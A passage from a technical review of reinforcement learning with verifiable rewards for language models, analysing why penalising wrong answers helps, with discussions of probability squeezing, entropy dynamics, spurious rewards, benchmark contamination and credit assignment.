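max(ρ − αs, 1),

where s increases as training progresses, so the weight falls from ρ to 1 at a rate set by α. They report that A3PO was effective with three models on five reasoning benchmarks. Since the method strengthens some rewards as well as some penalties, its success supports attention to token probability more than it supports penalties in particular.

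### Squeezing during reinforcement learning

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, attribute RLVR's tendency to improve pass@1 more than pass@k to the squeezing effect, and they describe this weakness as common. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2025 every 100 steps. Pass@128 did not rise steadily, whether they trained on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 problems. This fits their explanation, but it also fits others, such as a shortage of solvable problems or the noise of a 30-problem test.

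Their proof of the squeezing effect does not work. It lowers the penalised token's logit and holds all the others fixed, as Zhai and colleagues do. Every other token's probability then rises by the same proportion, so there is no squeezing. The proof reaches the opposite conclusion because of a sign error. Ren's analysis doesn't have this problem, because it includes the increases in the other logits.

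Applying the effect to whole answers is also less simple than Huo and colleagues suggest. A 500-token answer is almost always very unlikely as a whole, even when nearly every token in it was the most likely one at its position. Penalising the answer therefore lowers the probability of many likely tokens and some unlikely ones. Treating all possible answers as options in a single softmax hides this mixture.

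Their remedy, Steering Probability Squeezing (SPS), alternates GRPO with short phases in which the model learns to imitate some of its own sampled answers. SPS favours unlikely answers and selects mostly wrong ones, adding right ones when there are too few. It may therefore make some answers more likely just after the verifier has marked them wrong. This is meant to widen the distribution, and the token-level results suggest that rewarding unlikely tokens can do so.

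The main experiments used two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, three sizes of training set and five competition tests. The following percentages are pass@128 averaged over the tests and training sets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 40.0 | 36.7 | 44.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | 34.7 | 48.7 | 50.0 |

With the smaller model, SPS beat GRPO in ten of the 15 comparisons and tied in five. With the larger model, it won six, lost six and tied three. Huo and colleagues describe a consistent advantage at 128 attempts, but against GRPO this is true only for the smaller model. On a separate distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, SPS matched or beat GRPO on all eight benchmarks.

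SPS sometimes had much lower first-attempt accuracy than GRPO. After training on 5,000 problems, the larger model averaged 8.9% on AIME 2024 with SPS and 17.4% with GRPO.

GRPO raised the larger model's pass@128 by 14 points on average, so any squeezing did not prevent a large improvement. Huo and colleagues suggest that squeezing is worse in the smaller model because its distribution is sharper to begin with. This agrees with the theory, but they don't report a direct comparison of how sharp the two models' token distributions were.

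Their other measurements give only limited support. They scored how similar the sampled answers were to one another, so a lower score means more diversity. The score was 88.3 before training, 88.2 after GRPO and 86.8 after SPS. SPS increased diversity slightly, but GRPO had not reduced it.

They also measured the log-probability of the answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely token. On AIME 2024, it was −124.3 for the base model, −122.4 for GRPO and −124.3 for SPS. On AIME 2025, the reported values for GRPO, SPS and another method are identical to seven decimal places, which suggests a copying error. GRPO's rewards could also raise this log-probability, so even a reliable difference would not show that penalties caused it.

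### Several plausible ways to continue

A penalty is less likely to entrench a single output when several outputs are already plausible. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a position where N tokens share almost all the probability equally, and states that when one of them is penalised, the probability it loses goes mainly to the other N − 1.

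The small-step rule gives the same result. S and the penalised token's probability are both about 1/N, so the threshold for gaining is close to zero. The other leading tokens gain noticeably, while tokens that were nearly impossible barely change. For example, if three tokens each have a probability of 0.30 and a fourth has 0.10, one penalty of size 1 on one of the three lowers its probability to 0.14 and raises the other two to 0.38 each. The fourth stays at about 0.10.

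Penalising an unlikely token also has a milder effect when there are several leaders. In the same example, a penalty on the fourth token lowers its probability to 0.03 and raises each leader's to 0.32. Probability still moves from an unlikely token to likely ones, but no leader gains at the expense of another. However, a small lead can grow, because each penalty on other tokens raises a stronger leader's logit by more than a weaker one's.

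RRV and colleagues also calculate how much one update changes the probability of the sampled token. If a single token has a probability of 1 − ε, the change is about ηAε², where A is the advantage. If N tokens share the probability equally, the change is ηA(1/N)(1 − 1/N). With ε = 0.01 and N = 4, the second change is almost 2,000 times as large as the first. Training can therefore take a long time to shift a model away from a continuation that has almost all the probability, and there are no plausible alternatives for the model to shift to.

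They created such alternatives before reinforcement learning began. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generate up to 64 correct solutions to each of about 7,100 school arithmetic problems, using prompts based on the mathematician George Pólya's problem-solving strategies. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions and applied GRPO. Compared with GRPO alone, this improved pass@64 by 2.85% on a 500-problem MATH test and by 6.55% on AIME 2025.

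These gains are consistent with the theory but are weak evidence for it, because training on varied correct solutions could help in other ways and GRPO uses rewards as well as penalties. A more direct test would measure the probabilities of alternative tokens before and after penalties at the points where solutions diverge.

### Effects on similar answers

The calculations so far treat each position in a text separately, but all positions share the same weights. In Ren's simplified model, the output matrix multiplies a vector that represents the preceding text. A penalty in one context changes the matrix, which changes the logits in every other context whose vector overlaps with the first context's vector. If both vectors have length 1 and their overlap (the dot product) is 0.8, the logits in the second context change 80% as much as those in the first. If the vectors are at right angles,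 the logits in the second context don't change.

Ren measured this spread between answers in supervised fine-tuning. He trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on preferred answers from two datasets of human and AI preferences. Throughout training, he tracked the log-probabilities of 14 kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. Rephrasings of the preferred answer became more likely at first, then less likely as the effect of similarity weakened and probability shifted from them to the preferred answer. Ungrammatical responses became less likely throughout.

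The model also became steadily more likely to respond to one question with a good answer to a different training question. Ren suggests that this could contribute to some hallucinations, in which a model reuses a phrase outside its proper context. All these measurements involve rewards. A penalty reverses the sign of the update, so it should make similar answers less likely too, which is useful if they share the mistake but harmful if they share correct reasoning.

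Such overlap can produce likelihood displacement in preference training, because the penalty on the rejected answer can undo the reward for the preferred one.

Suppose both answers contain the same useful token, T, in contexts whose vectors have length 1 and an overlap of 0.8. T has a probability of 0.5 in the preferred answer and 0.2 in the rejected one, and each context has only one alternative to T. In a step of size 1, the reward raises T's logit in the preferred context by 0.5. The penalty lowers it by 0.8 in the rejected context and, because of the overlap, by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the preferred one. T's logit in the preferred context therefore falls by 0.14, and the alternative's rises by 0.14. This lowers T's probability in the preferred answer from 0.50 to 0.43, although the data favour that answer.

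This is a concern for training meant to make models safer. Ren cites work by Razin and colleagues on DPO, and by Deng and colleagues on GRPO, in which models moved away from the intended behaviour despite correct training data. He also cites Rafailov and colleagues, who found that a model can get better at distinguishing preferred from rejected responses while both kinds get worse. If both answers in a pair lose probability, other answers must gain it, and the preference data don't directly constrain which ones.

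In RLVR, a wrong solution often contains correct steps that also appear in right solutions. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), Deng and colleagues estimate how each token in a wrong answer affects the likelihood of right answers. They identify a group of tokens that training should not penalise, because doing so makes right answers less likely. Ren, who draws on this paper for his account of GRPO, reports that the resulting method improved the average mathematics scores of several Qwen2.5 models. The ResRL method uses a related idea, reducing penalties on content that wrong answers share with right ones.

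### Collapse onto one token or drift into garbled text

Penalties can fail by concentrating probability on a single token or by spreading it across so many poor tokens that the output becomes meaningless. Even with the same penalties, which failure occurs can depend on whether the most likely token has a plausible alternative.

Suppose the most likely token starts with a probability of 0.90 and receives 11 penalties of size 1 from a fixed dataset. In one case, 1,000 implausible tokens share the other 0.10 equally. In the other case, the second most likely token has 0.05 and 500 implausible tokens share the remaining 0.05.

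| Case | Leader | Runner-up | All implausible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runner-up, start | 0.90 | none | 0.10 |
| No runner-up, after 11 penalties | 0.50 | none | 0.50 |
| With runner-up, start | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| With runner-up, after 11 penalties | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

Without a runner-up, the model now produces an implausible token half the time, although each such token is still very unlikely. If there is a runner-up, probability concentrates on that token, so the penalty works only if the runner-up is right.

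Zhai and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared unlearning methods. One rival method pushes the logits of the whole vocabulary towards equality, which gives implausible tokens a larger share of the probability. It lowered the fluency score of Llama-2-7B from 0.86 to 0.48, but that of Llama-3.1-8B only from 0.85 to 0.81, so flattening the distribution doesn't always make the text much less fluent.

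Collapse is the greater danger when training keeps penalising unlikely tokens where one token already dominates. The risk of drift rises when training repeatedly penalises the most probable token and the alternatives are all poor. Penalising wrong answers in RLVR risks drift because the penalty also falls on the correct words and symbols in those answers, which may have no good substitute.

Tang and colleagues explain the garbled text from Qwen3-8B-Base in this way. But garbled answers are also wrong, so training on fresh samples should penalise the irrelevant tokens too. Sampling noise and reusing each batch could still have let irrelevant tokens gain probability faster than new penalties removed it.

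Rewards can limit both failures because they raise the probability of a particular output that the verifier has accepted, regardless of which output is second most likely under the prior. This may be why Zhu and colleagues saw no long-term decline when they added rewards a tenth as strong as the penalties.

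## The explanation from preserved diversity and prior knowledge

A pretrained model often has some chance of solving a problem that it usually gets wrong. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of the MATH test problems on the first attempt and 97% within 256 attempts. According to Zhu and colleagues, penalties help because they remove errors and change little else, so right answers that the model could already produce become more common. Rewards do damage by concentrating probability on the few right answers that the model happened to sample.

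This explanation combines a claim about diversity with a claim about prior knowledge. The two claims need separate tests, because a model can produce varied answers that are all wrong.

### Entropy under rewards and penalties

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, entropy on the MATH test set barely changed under negative-only training, dropped quickly under positive-only training, and declined gradually under PPO and GRPO. PPO's entropy rose slightly late in training, which Zhu and colleagues tentatively attribute to its value network.

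They also counted the training problems on which all eight sampled answers were right. Positive-only training produced the largest share of these problems, which they take as a sign of overfitting. But successful training should also produce such problems, so the count doesn't show whether the model overfitted or learned.

The paper's gradient analysis gives two reasons why penalties should preserve the model's prior knowledge. One is that the push on a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability under the model. A penalty therefore barely affects tokens whose probability is close to 1, such as those required by grammar. However, a reward has the same factor, so it barely affects these tokens either.

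The other reason is that negative-only training stops updating on a problem once the model no longer gets it wrong. This protection is only partial, because penalties on other problems still change the weights that all problems share. Zhu and colleagues concede that it may not be enough over long training.

### How an update changes entropy

Suppose an update changes the logit of each token v by a small amount d(v). The derivative of the entropy H with respect to z(v) is −p(v)(log p(v) + H), so the total change is

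change in H ≈ −Σ p(v) d(v) (log p(v) + H).

The average of log p(v) over the model's own tokens is −H. The bracket therefore measures how far a token's log-probability lies above or below the average, and the sum is a covariance:

change in H ≈ −Cov(log p, d).

Entropy falls when training mainly raises the logits of tokens that are already likely, and rises when it mainly raises those of unlikely tokens.

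In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive this relation and connect it to the advantage. Under the natural policy gradient, the logit change d(v) is the step size η times the token's advantage A(v), so entropy changes by −η Cov(log p, A). The ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each logit change by p(v), so entropy changes by −η Cov(log p, pA) when the baseline is the expected reward.

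For example, four tokens A, B, C and D might have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. If only A is right, the average ordinary update changes their logits by +0.24, −0.15, −0.06 and −0.03 times the step size. The covariance is 0.099, so a step of 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.010. If only C is right, the changes are −0.06, −0.025, +0.09 and −0.005 times the step size. The covariance is then −0.028, so the same step raises entropy by about 0.003.

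In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the covariance stayed mostly positive, which explains why entropy kept falling. The models usually gave more probability to tokens with a high advantage, and training increased it further. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) objects that their estimate of the entropy change is distorted because it treats different contexts as equivalent. The objection is to how they apply the formula across a whole batch, and the derivation for a single context still holds.

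### Why positive-only training loses more entropy

The covariance formula can't explain the gap between Zhu and colleagues' two entropy curves. With fresh samples, positive-only and negative-only training have the same average effect on every logit and so, for small steps, on entropy. They differ only in their baseline, which adds a constant to every advantage and leaves the covariance unchanged.

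Sampling noise may be one reason positive-only training reduces entropy. Suppose a model gives two right answers, each with a probability of 0.5. Positive-only training with a step of 0.1 raises the probability of the sampled answer to 0.525 and lowers entropy by about 0.001. The average change in each logit is zero, but entropy falls whichever answer is sampled. Negative-only training leaves entropy unchanged because there is no wrong answer to penalise.

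The reverse happens on a problem with two equally likely wrong answers and no right one. A penalty on either answer lowers entropy by the same 0.001, while positive-only training makes no update. So if noise is the main cause, which method loses more entropy should depend on how often the model is right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right more often than not on MATH, so positive-only training would lose more. Much harder training problems could narrow or reverse the gap, but Zhu and colleagues trained only on MATH.

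*UloRL* (2025) also disputes that rewards themselves cause the loss of entropy. It attributes the loss to further training on already mastered tokens in right answers, meaning tokens to which the model assigns a probability above a high threshold. In experiments on three models, entropy gradually fell under ordinary training but rose when these tokens were left out.

This agrees with the covariance formula, but leaving out these tokens also changes the balance of the update, because the penalties on equally likely tokens in wrong answers remain and push entropy up. The experiment shows that training can reward right answers without losing entropy, but it doesn't show that the mastered tokens account for all of the entropy loss.

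### Whether higher entropy improves the model

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. Without any measure to preserve entropy, accuracy R followed

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when entropy reaches zero. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, the first 200 steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain. Cui and colleagues conclude that the model trades entropy for accuracy and stops improving when it has no entropy left.

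A close fit between entropy and accuracy does not show that one causes the other. Both change quickly at the start of training and then level off, so a smooth curve could connect them even if they shared only a common cause. In Zhu and colleagues' negative-only run, first-attempt accuracy on MATH rose while entropy stayed near its starting level, which is also an exception to the trade between the two. This is good evidence that a model can improve without losing entropy, but not that the preserved entropy caused the improvement.

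A better test is to preserve entropy another way. Cui and colleagues developed two methods that limit updates on the tokens contributing most to the covariance. Clip-Cov removes the updates on a small random selection of these tokens, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the high-covariance tokens' probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for a widely used training program, compares both methods with GRPO and with a higher upper clipping limit, which lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over seven mathematics benchmarks.

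| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

After GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's entropy stayed more than ten times as high. The gains were largest on difficult problems. On AIME 2025, the larger model scored 30.8% with KL-Cov and 16.2% with GRPO. All these methods use both rewards and penalties, so training can benefit from slower entropy loss without relying on penalties alone. But the two new methods also change which tokens the model learns from, and that may account for some of the gain.

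Preserving entropy indiscriminately works less well. Cui and colleagues found ordinary entropy regularisation ineffective, which fits Zhu and colleagues' warning that an entropy bonus can promote implausible tokens. Zhu and colleagues based this warning on the gradients and did not compare negative-only training with a run that relied on a strong entropy bonus. If they are right, the amount of entropy matters less than which alternatives remain probable.

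Xu and colleagues included a method that deliberately minimises entropy without using a verifier, which provides a test in the other direction. Averaged over five benchmarks, pass@16 went from 46.9% to 47.2% on Qwen3-4B and stayed at 44.9% on Qwen3-8B. With 512 attempts on the programming benchmark CodeContests, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 51.1% before training to 51.5% after. If lower entropy were enough to reduce pass@k at large k, this score should have dropped. However, the test is weak if the method reduced entropy only slightly.

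Other work finds no general relationship between entropy and performance. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy does not reliably predict performance on most benchmarks, and that the correlation depends heavily on the task. But it finds that models that lose more entropy are worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy less well. In the long programming runs in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, entropy was not correlated with pass@100.

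Token entropy is a poor measure of varied reasoning. A model that varies between "thus" and "therefore" has some entropy even if it always uses the same method to solve a problem. Garbled text also has high entropy. Variation improves pass@k only when it includes different attempts at the solution.

A direct test would hold entropy at the same level in a positive-only run and a negative-only run, then compare their pass@k. This looks feasible, because *EntroPIC* (2025) describes a feedback controller that keeps entropy near a chosen target. If the gap between the runs at large k disappeared, lost entropy would be a plausible cause. If the gap remained, entropy would be only a side effect. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues controlled entropy in this way.

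### Improvement from random rewards

Some surprising evidence supports the claim about prior knowledge. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. In the first version of the paper, they reported the following gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

| What training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
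|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among the samples | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards should have no average effect, because they don't depend on the answer and so act like a random baseline. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. With random rewards, a token whose probability has risen past the upper clipping limit can still be penalised but no longer rewarded, so training lowers its probability on average. The reverse holds below the lower limit, where training raises the probability on average.

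These pushes favour tokens that were already likely. At the usual limits, a token with a starting probability of 0.05 reaches its upper limit at 0.06 and is then pushed down. A token that starts at 0.9 can only be pushed up, because its upper limit would be 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping can therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies even when the rewards are random.

One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is solving problems by writing code without running it. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing such code from 65% to over 90%. Other model families lacked a habit as useful to strengthen, and the same rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

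Memorisation of test problems may also explain the gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

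A third explanation, also described in *Checking the Checkers*, emphasises the strength of the starting model. On this account, the clipping effect is too small to carry a learning signal, and models outside the Qwen family can also improve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy and gives no information about correctness. It warns that training can settle on confident but poor answers, so controlling entropy can't replace real rewards. Its training data are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, which makes contamination less likely in its experiments.

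The size of the gains is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that the base-model scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, differed from those in official releases or standardised tests. If a base model scores too low because it mishandles the prompt, training can produce a large gain just by correcting its format. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least outperform a prompt containing a few worked examples, which requires no training.

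### Consequences for negative-only training

Zhu and colleagues obtained their main results with the same model, and MATH-500 comes from the test set they used. Their 12.5-point gain on MATH therefore does not by itself show that the model learned from the verifier's marks. AIME 2025 is a cleaner test because its problems were published after Qwen2.5-Math-7B was released, and *Checking the Checkers* notes that the gains from spurious rewards largely vanished on it. Negative-only training improved pass@1 there by 3.9 points, equivalent to solving just over one more problem out of 30.

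A useful control would penalise the same number of answers but choose them at random. If the answers were freshly sampled, these penalties would have no effect on average. If the model still improved as much as under negative-only training, the gain would come from its existing tendencies or from details of the algorithm, not from the verifier's marks. Zhu and colleagues did not include this control.

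*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure what a model can already do. It introduces the term "reachability" for the performance a model can reach through further training without feedback on correctness. In one experiment, training two model checkpoints on the same sampled answers with the same random rewards changed one more than the other, so the difference must have come from their starting weights.

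Another experiment replaced the problem in each prompt with random tokens. OLMo-2's final accuracy differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a maths problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A prompt can therefore bring out useful behaviour even without a problem in it, and random updates may then strengthen that behaviour.

These results support the claim that training outcomes depend on the prior, but they don't show that a stronger prior always makes penalties more effective. The distilled DeepSeek model that Tang and colleagues used had already learned reasoning from a much larger model, yet penalties alone made it worse.

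Penalties may work best when a model has an ability it seldom uses. The clearest example is Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode, because the model already reasoned well in thinking mode. But this does not explain why training the distilled model only on wrong answers failed, while training it on both right and wrong answers succeeded. To be useful, the explanation would need a measure of unused ability, taken before training, that predicts this difference.

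### What base models can already solve

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supports the view that RLVR mostly brings out existing abilities. It compares base models with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. Pass@256 also tended to fall during training, even while pass@1 was still rising.

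Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether the base models' correct answers were lucky guesses. They read the reasoning behind each correct answer to the GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. On similarly difficult AIME 2024 problems, the base model had a sound solution to five out of six, not counting one ambiguous case, and the trained model to four out of six. The samples are small, but they suggest that guessing does not explain most of the base model's lead.

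They also found that the trained models' solutions were already reasonably likely under the base models. They concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample but does not teach new reasoning. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add patterns that the base model lacked.

The probability argument has a weakness, because a text can look plausible token by token and still be almost impossible to sample. If each token in a 500-token solution has a probability of 0.8, the whole solution has a probability of about 10^−48. Many differently worded solutions may use the same idea, so the chance of finding the idea may be much higher. But a solution's plausibility doesn't show that the base model would ever find it.

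Yue and colleagues studied training that uses both rewards and penalties, so their results do not show which of the two narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that rewards do, because training with penalties alone was the only method that kept pass@256 on MATH at the base model's level. But it did not raise pass@256 above that level, as one would expect if penalties mainly bring out solutions that the base model can already produce.

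### Whether penalties create new abilities

Xu and colleagues argue that penalties can enable a model to solve problems that the base model can't solve even with hundreds of attempts. On two programming benchmarks, their negative-only method outperformed the base model at every number of attempts they tested from four to 512, and its lead was much larger at 512 than at four. Tang and colleagues also link penalties to discovery, because negative-only training produced more phrases that had not appeared before.

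A higher pass@k at large k is not enough to prove this. Suppose the base model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Its chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is 1 − 0.999^256, or about 23%. If training raises the chance per attempt to 1%, the chance within 256 attempts rises to 92%. Pass@256 has quadrupled, although training only made the model more likely to solve a problem it could already solve.

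Failing at every attempt doesn't prove that the base model lacks the ability either. A model that fails 512 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. More failed attempts would lower this limit, but the true rate is never exactly zero because softmax gives every possible text some probability. As Yue and colleagues point out, an astronomically large number of attempts would find a correct solution even if every token were chosen uniformly at random.

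A fall in pass@k is not conclusive either. If training lowers a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 0.1%, pass@256 drops from 92% to 23%, but the model can still produce the solution, and a different prompt or sampling temperature might make it common again. Averages can also hide changes. A model that starts solving ten problems and stops solving ten others has the same score as before, even if the ten new ones required an ability it lacked.

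The disagreement is therefore partly about how rare a solution must be before it counts as new. Training that raises the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in ten is useful in practice, even if the solution was already possible. For explaining why penalties work, it matters more where the information that made the solution more likely came from.

The prior can't supply much of that information when the model has almost no chance of solving a problem, because penalties then mostly move probability from some wrong answers to others. Xu and colleagues' method makes no update on a problem if all 16 sampled answers fail the available checks. Until the model starts to produce answers that pass, it can improve on that problem only by training on other problems, which changes the weights they share.

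## The explanation from what wrong answers reveal

Wrong answers may themselves provide the information that makes a right answer more likely. Training only on correct solutions gives a model examples of acceptable answers but no direct evidence that a plausible variant is wrong. On this view, wrong answers help by supplying that evidence. The most useful ones are near misses, which are plausible and close to a right answer.

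If the benefit lies in the data, wrong answers should also help under training methods without a penalty. Some of the most striking evidence comes from such methods.

### How much information a mark carries

In information theory, the less likely an event is, the more information it carries. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a mark of "right" carries −log₂ p bits and a mark of "wrong" carries −log₂(1 − p) bits. The last two columns show each figure multiplied by how often the mark occurs.

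| Success rate | Bits in a "right" | Bits in a "wrong" | Average per answer from "right" | Average per answer from "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.42 | 2.00 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

A failure is more informative than a success when a model succeeds more than half the time. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B succeeds 63% of the time on MATH, where a failure carries 1.44 bits and a success 0.66. It succeeds only 6% of the time on AIME 2025, where a failure carries 0.09 bits and a success 4.04. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained on problems of about the difficulty at which wrong answers provide the most information in total.

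How much a wrong answer reveals also depends on which answer it is. Suppose the probabilities in the example of Australia's capital (0.6 for Sydney, 0.3 for Canberra and 0.1 for Melbourne) are the model's beliefs about which city is right. Learning that Sydney is wrong then provides 1.32 bits of information and raises the probability of Canberra to 0.75. Learning that Melbourne is wrong provides only 0.15 bits and raises it to 0.33. Learning the right answer provides 1.74 bits, so ruling out the model's most confident mistake provides about three-quarters as much information. This fits the success of LENS, which scores wrong answers by the model's confidence in them.

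But the calculation cannot explain why positive-only and negative-only training give different results. Positive-only training also uses the verifier's marks to decide which answers to skip, and with fresh samples the two methods have the same average update. The number of bits also doesn't show how much of the information a gradient step uses. One penalty of size 1 on Sydney leaves its probability at 0.44, although the mark has ruled it out completely.

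### Learning from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, built a model that let them vary the numbers of right and wrong examples separately. They started from a pretrained model and trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen network. One adapter learned from questions paired with right answers, and the other from questions paired with wrong ones. Both learned by ordinary supervised training. To answer a test question, the combined model, called Likra, scores each option by

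log p₊(answer) − log p₋(answer),

where p₊ is the probability under the adapter trained on right answers and p₋ the probability under the one trained on wrong answers. It then picks the option with the highest score. No update ever penalises an answer, and the subtraction at test time takes the place of a penalty. Because a two-part model of this kind cannot easily generate text, Hamdan and Yuret tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

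The main benchmark was ARC, a set of school science questions, with 6,615 for training and 1,172 for testing. Each wrong example paired a question with one of its incorrect options, chosen at random. With Mistral-7B as the starting model, Likra's accuracy rose sharply between 64 and 256 wrong examples. Going from 64 to 128, which takes only eight more updates, added nearly 15 percentage points. Doubling the number of right examples in ordinary fine-tuning added less than one point on average.

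The final accuracies, in percent, include results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short description.

| Starting model | Benchmark | No fine-tuning | Right answers only | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | ARC | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

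Examples of right answers were almost unnecessary. When Hamdan and Yuret replaced the adapter trained on right answers with the unmodified base model, the learning curve jumped similarly and still rose well above that of ordinary fine-tuning.

A further experiment tested whether the wrong answers had to be plausible. One training set used wrong options from the same question, such as "salt water" for a question about which substance is a compound. Another used answers to other ARC questions, and a third used text from unrelated benchmarks, such as "is playing the piano". The wrong options from the same question worked best, but even the unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%, above the 66% from training on right answers.

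To see what each adapter had learned, they measured how the likelihood of different answers to the test questions changed during training. Training on right answers made right answers more likely and irrelevant text less likely, but barely lowered the likelihood of plausible wrong answers. Training on wrong answers made plausible wrong answers much more likely and right answers less likely, even though the fine-tuning data for this adapter contained no right answers. Negative examples thus sharpened the distinction between right answers and near misses, which positive examples had left unclear.

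### What the jump in accuracy means

The jump is too large for the wrong answers to have taught the model the facts it needed. If a question has four equally likely options, ruling out one carries 0.42 bits, so 128 wrong answers carry about 53 bits. 128 right answers carry 256 bits, yet they helped much less. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge and that the wrong answers made it usable. Their experiment therefore supports the explanation from prior knowledge as much as it supports the idea that wrong answers are informative.

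Some of the gain may also come from the subtraction. Each adapter's log-probability is the base model's value plus the change from fine-tuning, so the base model's value cancels and Likra ranks options only by how fine-tuning changed their log-probabilities. This could help by removing the base model's preference for common phrases, whatever the extra examples contain, which might also explain why unrelated text was useful. When Hamdan and Yuret varied the weight on the subtracted term, accuracy peaked at a weight of 0.9 to 1.0, where almost all of the base model's preference cancels.

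A fairer comparison would give right answers the same advantage, by ranking options by how much training on right answers raised their likelihood. Hamdan and Yuret do not report this test. Also, a language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, so the adapter may have learned to recognise machine-written text as well as implausible events.

Multiple-choice tests also supply the candidate answers, so a model only has to rank a few options correctly. In RLVR the model must produce the right answer itself, so learning to rank that answer above three wrong ones doesn't help if the model never writes it.

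### Assigning blame within a solution

A long solution can be wrong because of a single step. Suppose pens cost £2 for three, and a model has to find the price of 12 pens after a 25% discount. It writes:

1. Twelve pens make four groups of three.
2. Four groups cost £8.
3. A quarter of £8 is £4.
4. The price is £8 − £4 = £4.

The right answer is £6, and the only mistake is in step 3, but negative-only training penalises all four steps at full strength. Finding the faulty step requires estimating the model's chance of success after each step. A program can do this by having the model finish the solution many times from that point and counting the right answers. The table gives illustrative values.

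| Point in the solution | Chance of reaching the right answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 0.6 | |
| After step 1 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| After step 2 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| After step 3 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| After step 4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

In reinforcement learning, the chance of success after a step is the step's Q-value, and the change in that chance is its advantage. The advantages of the four steps add up to −0.6. With the mean reward as the baseline, ordinary training would give each step an advantage of −0.6, including the two that helped.

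Ordinary training still assigns credit correctly over many fresh samples. Suppose the model makes a good start 80% of the time and a bad start otherwise, and succeeds after 70% of good starts and 20% of bad ones. Negative-only training then penalises the good start in 24% of samples and the bad start in 16%. Each penalty on the good start lowers the good start's logit by 0.2, and each penalty on the bad start raises that same logit by 0.8. The average change is −0.24 × 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.8 = +0.08, so the good start becomes more likely even though training penalises it more often.

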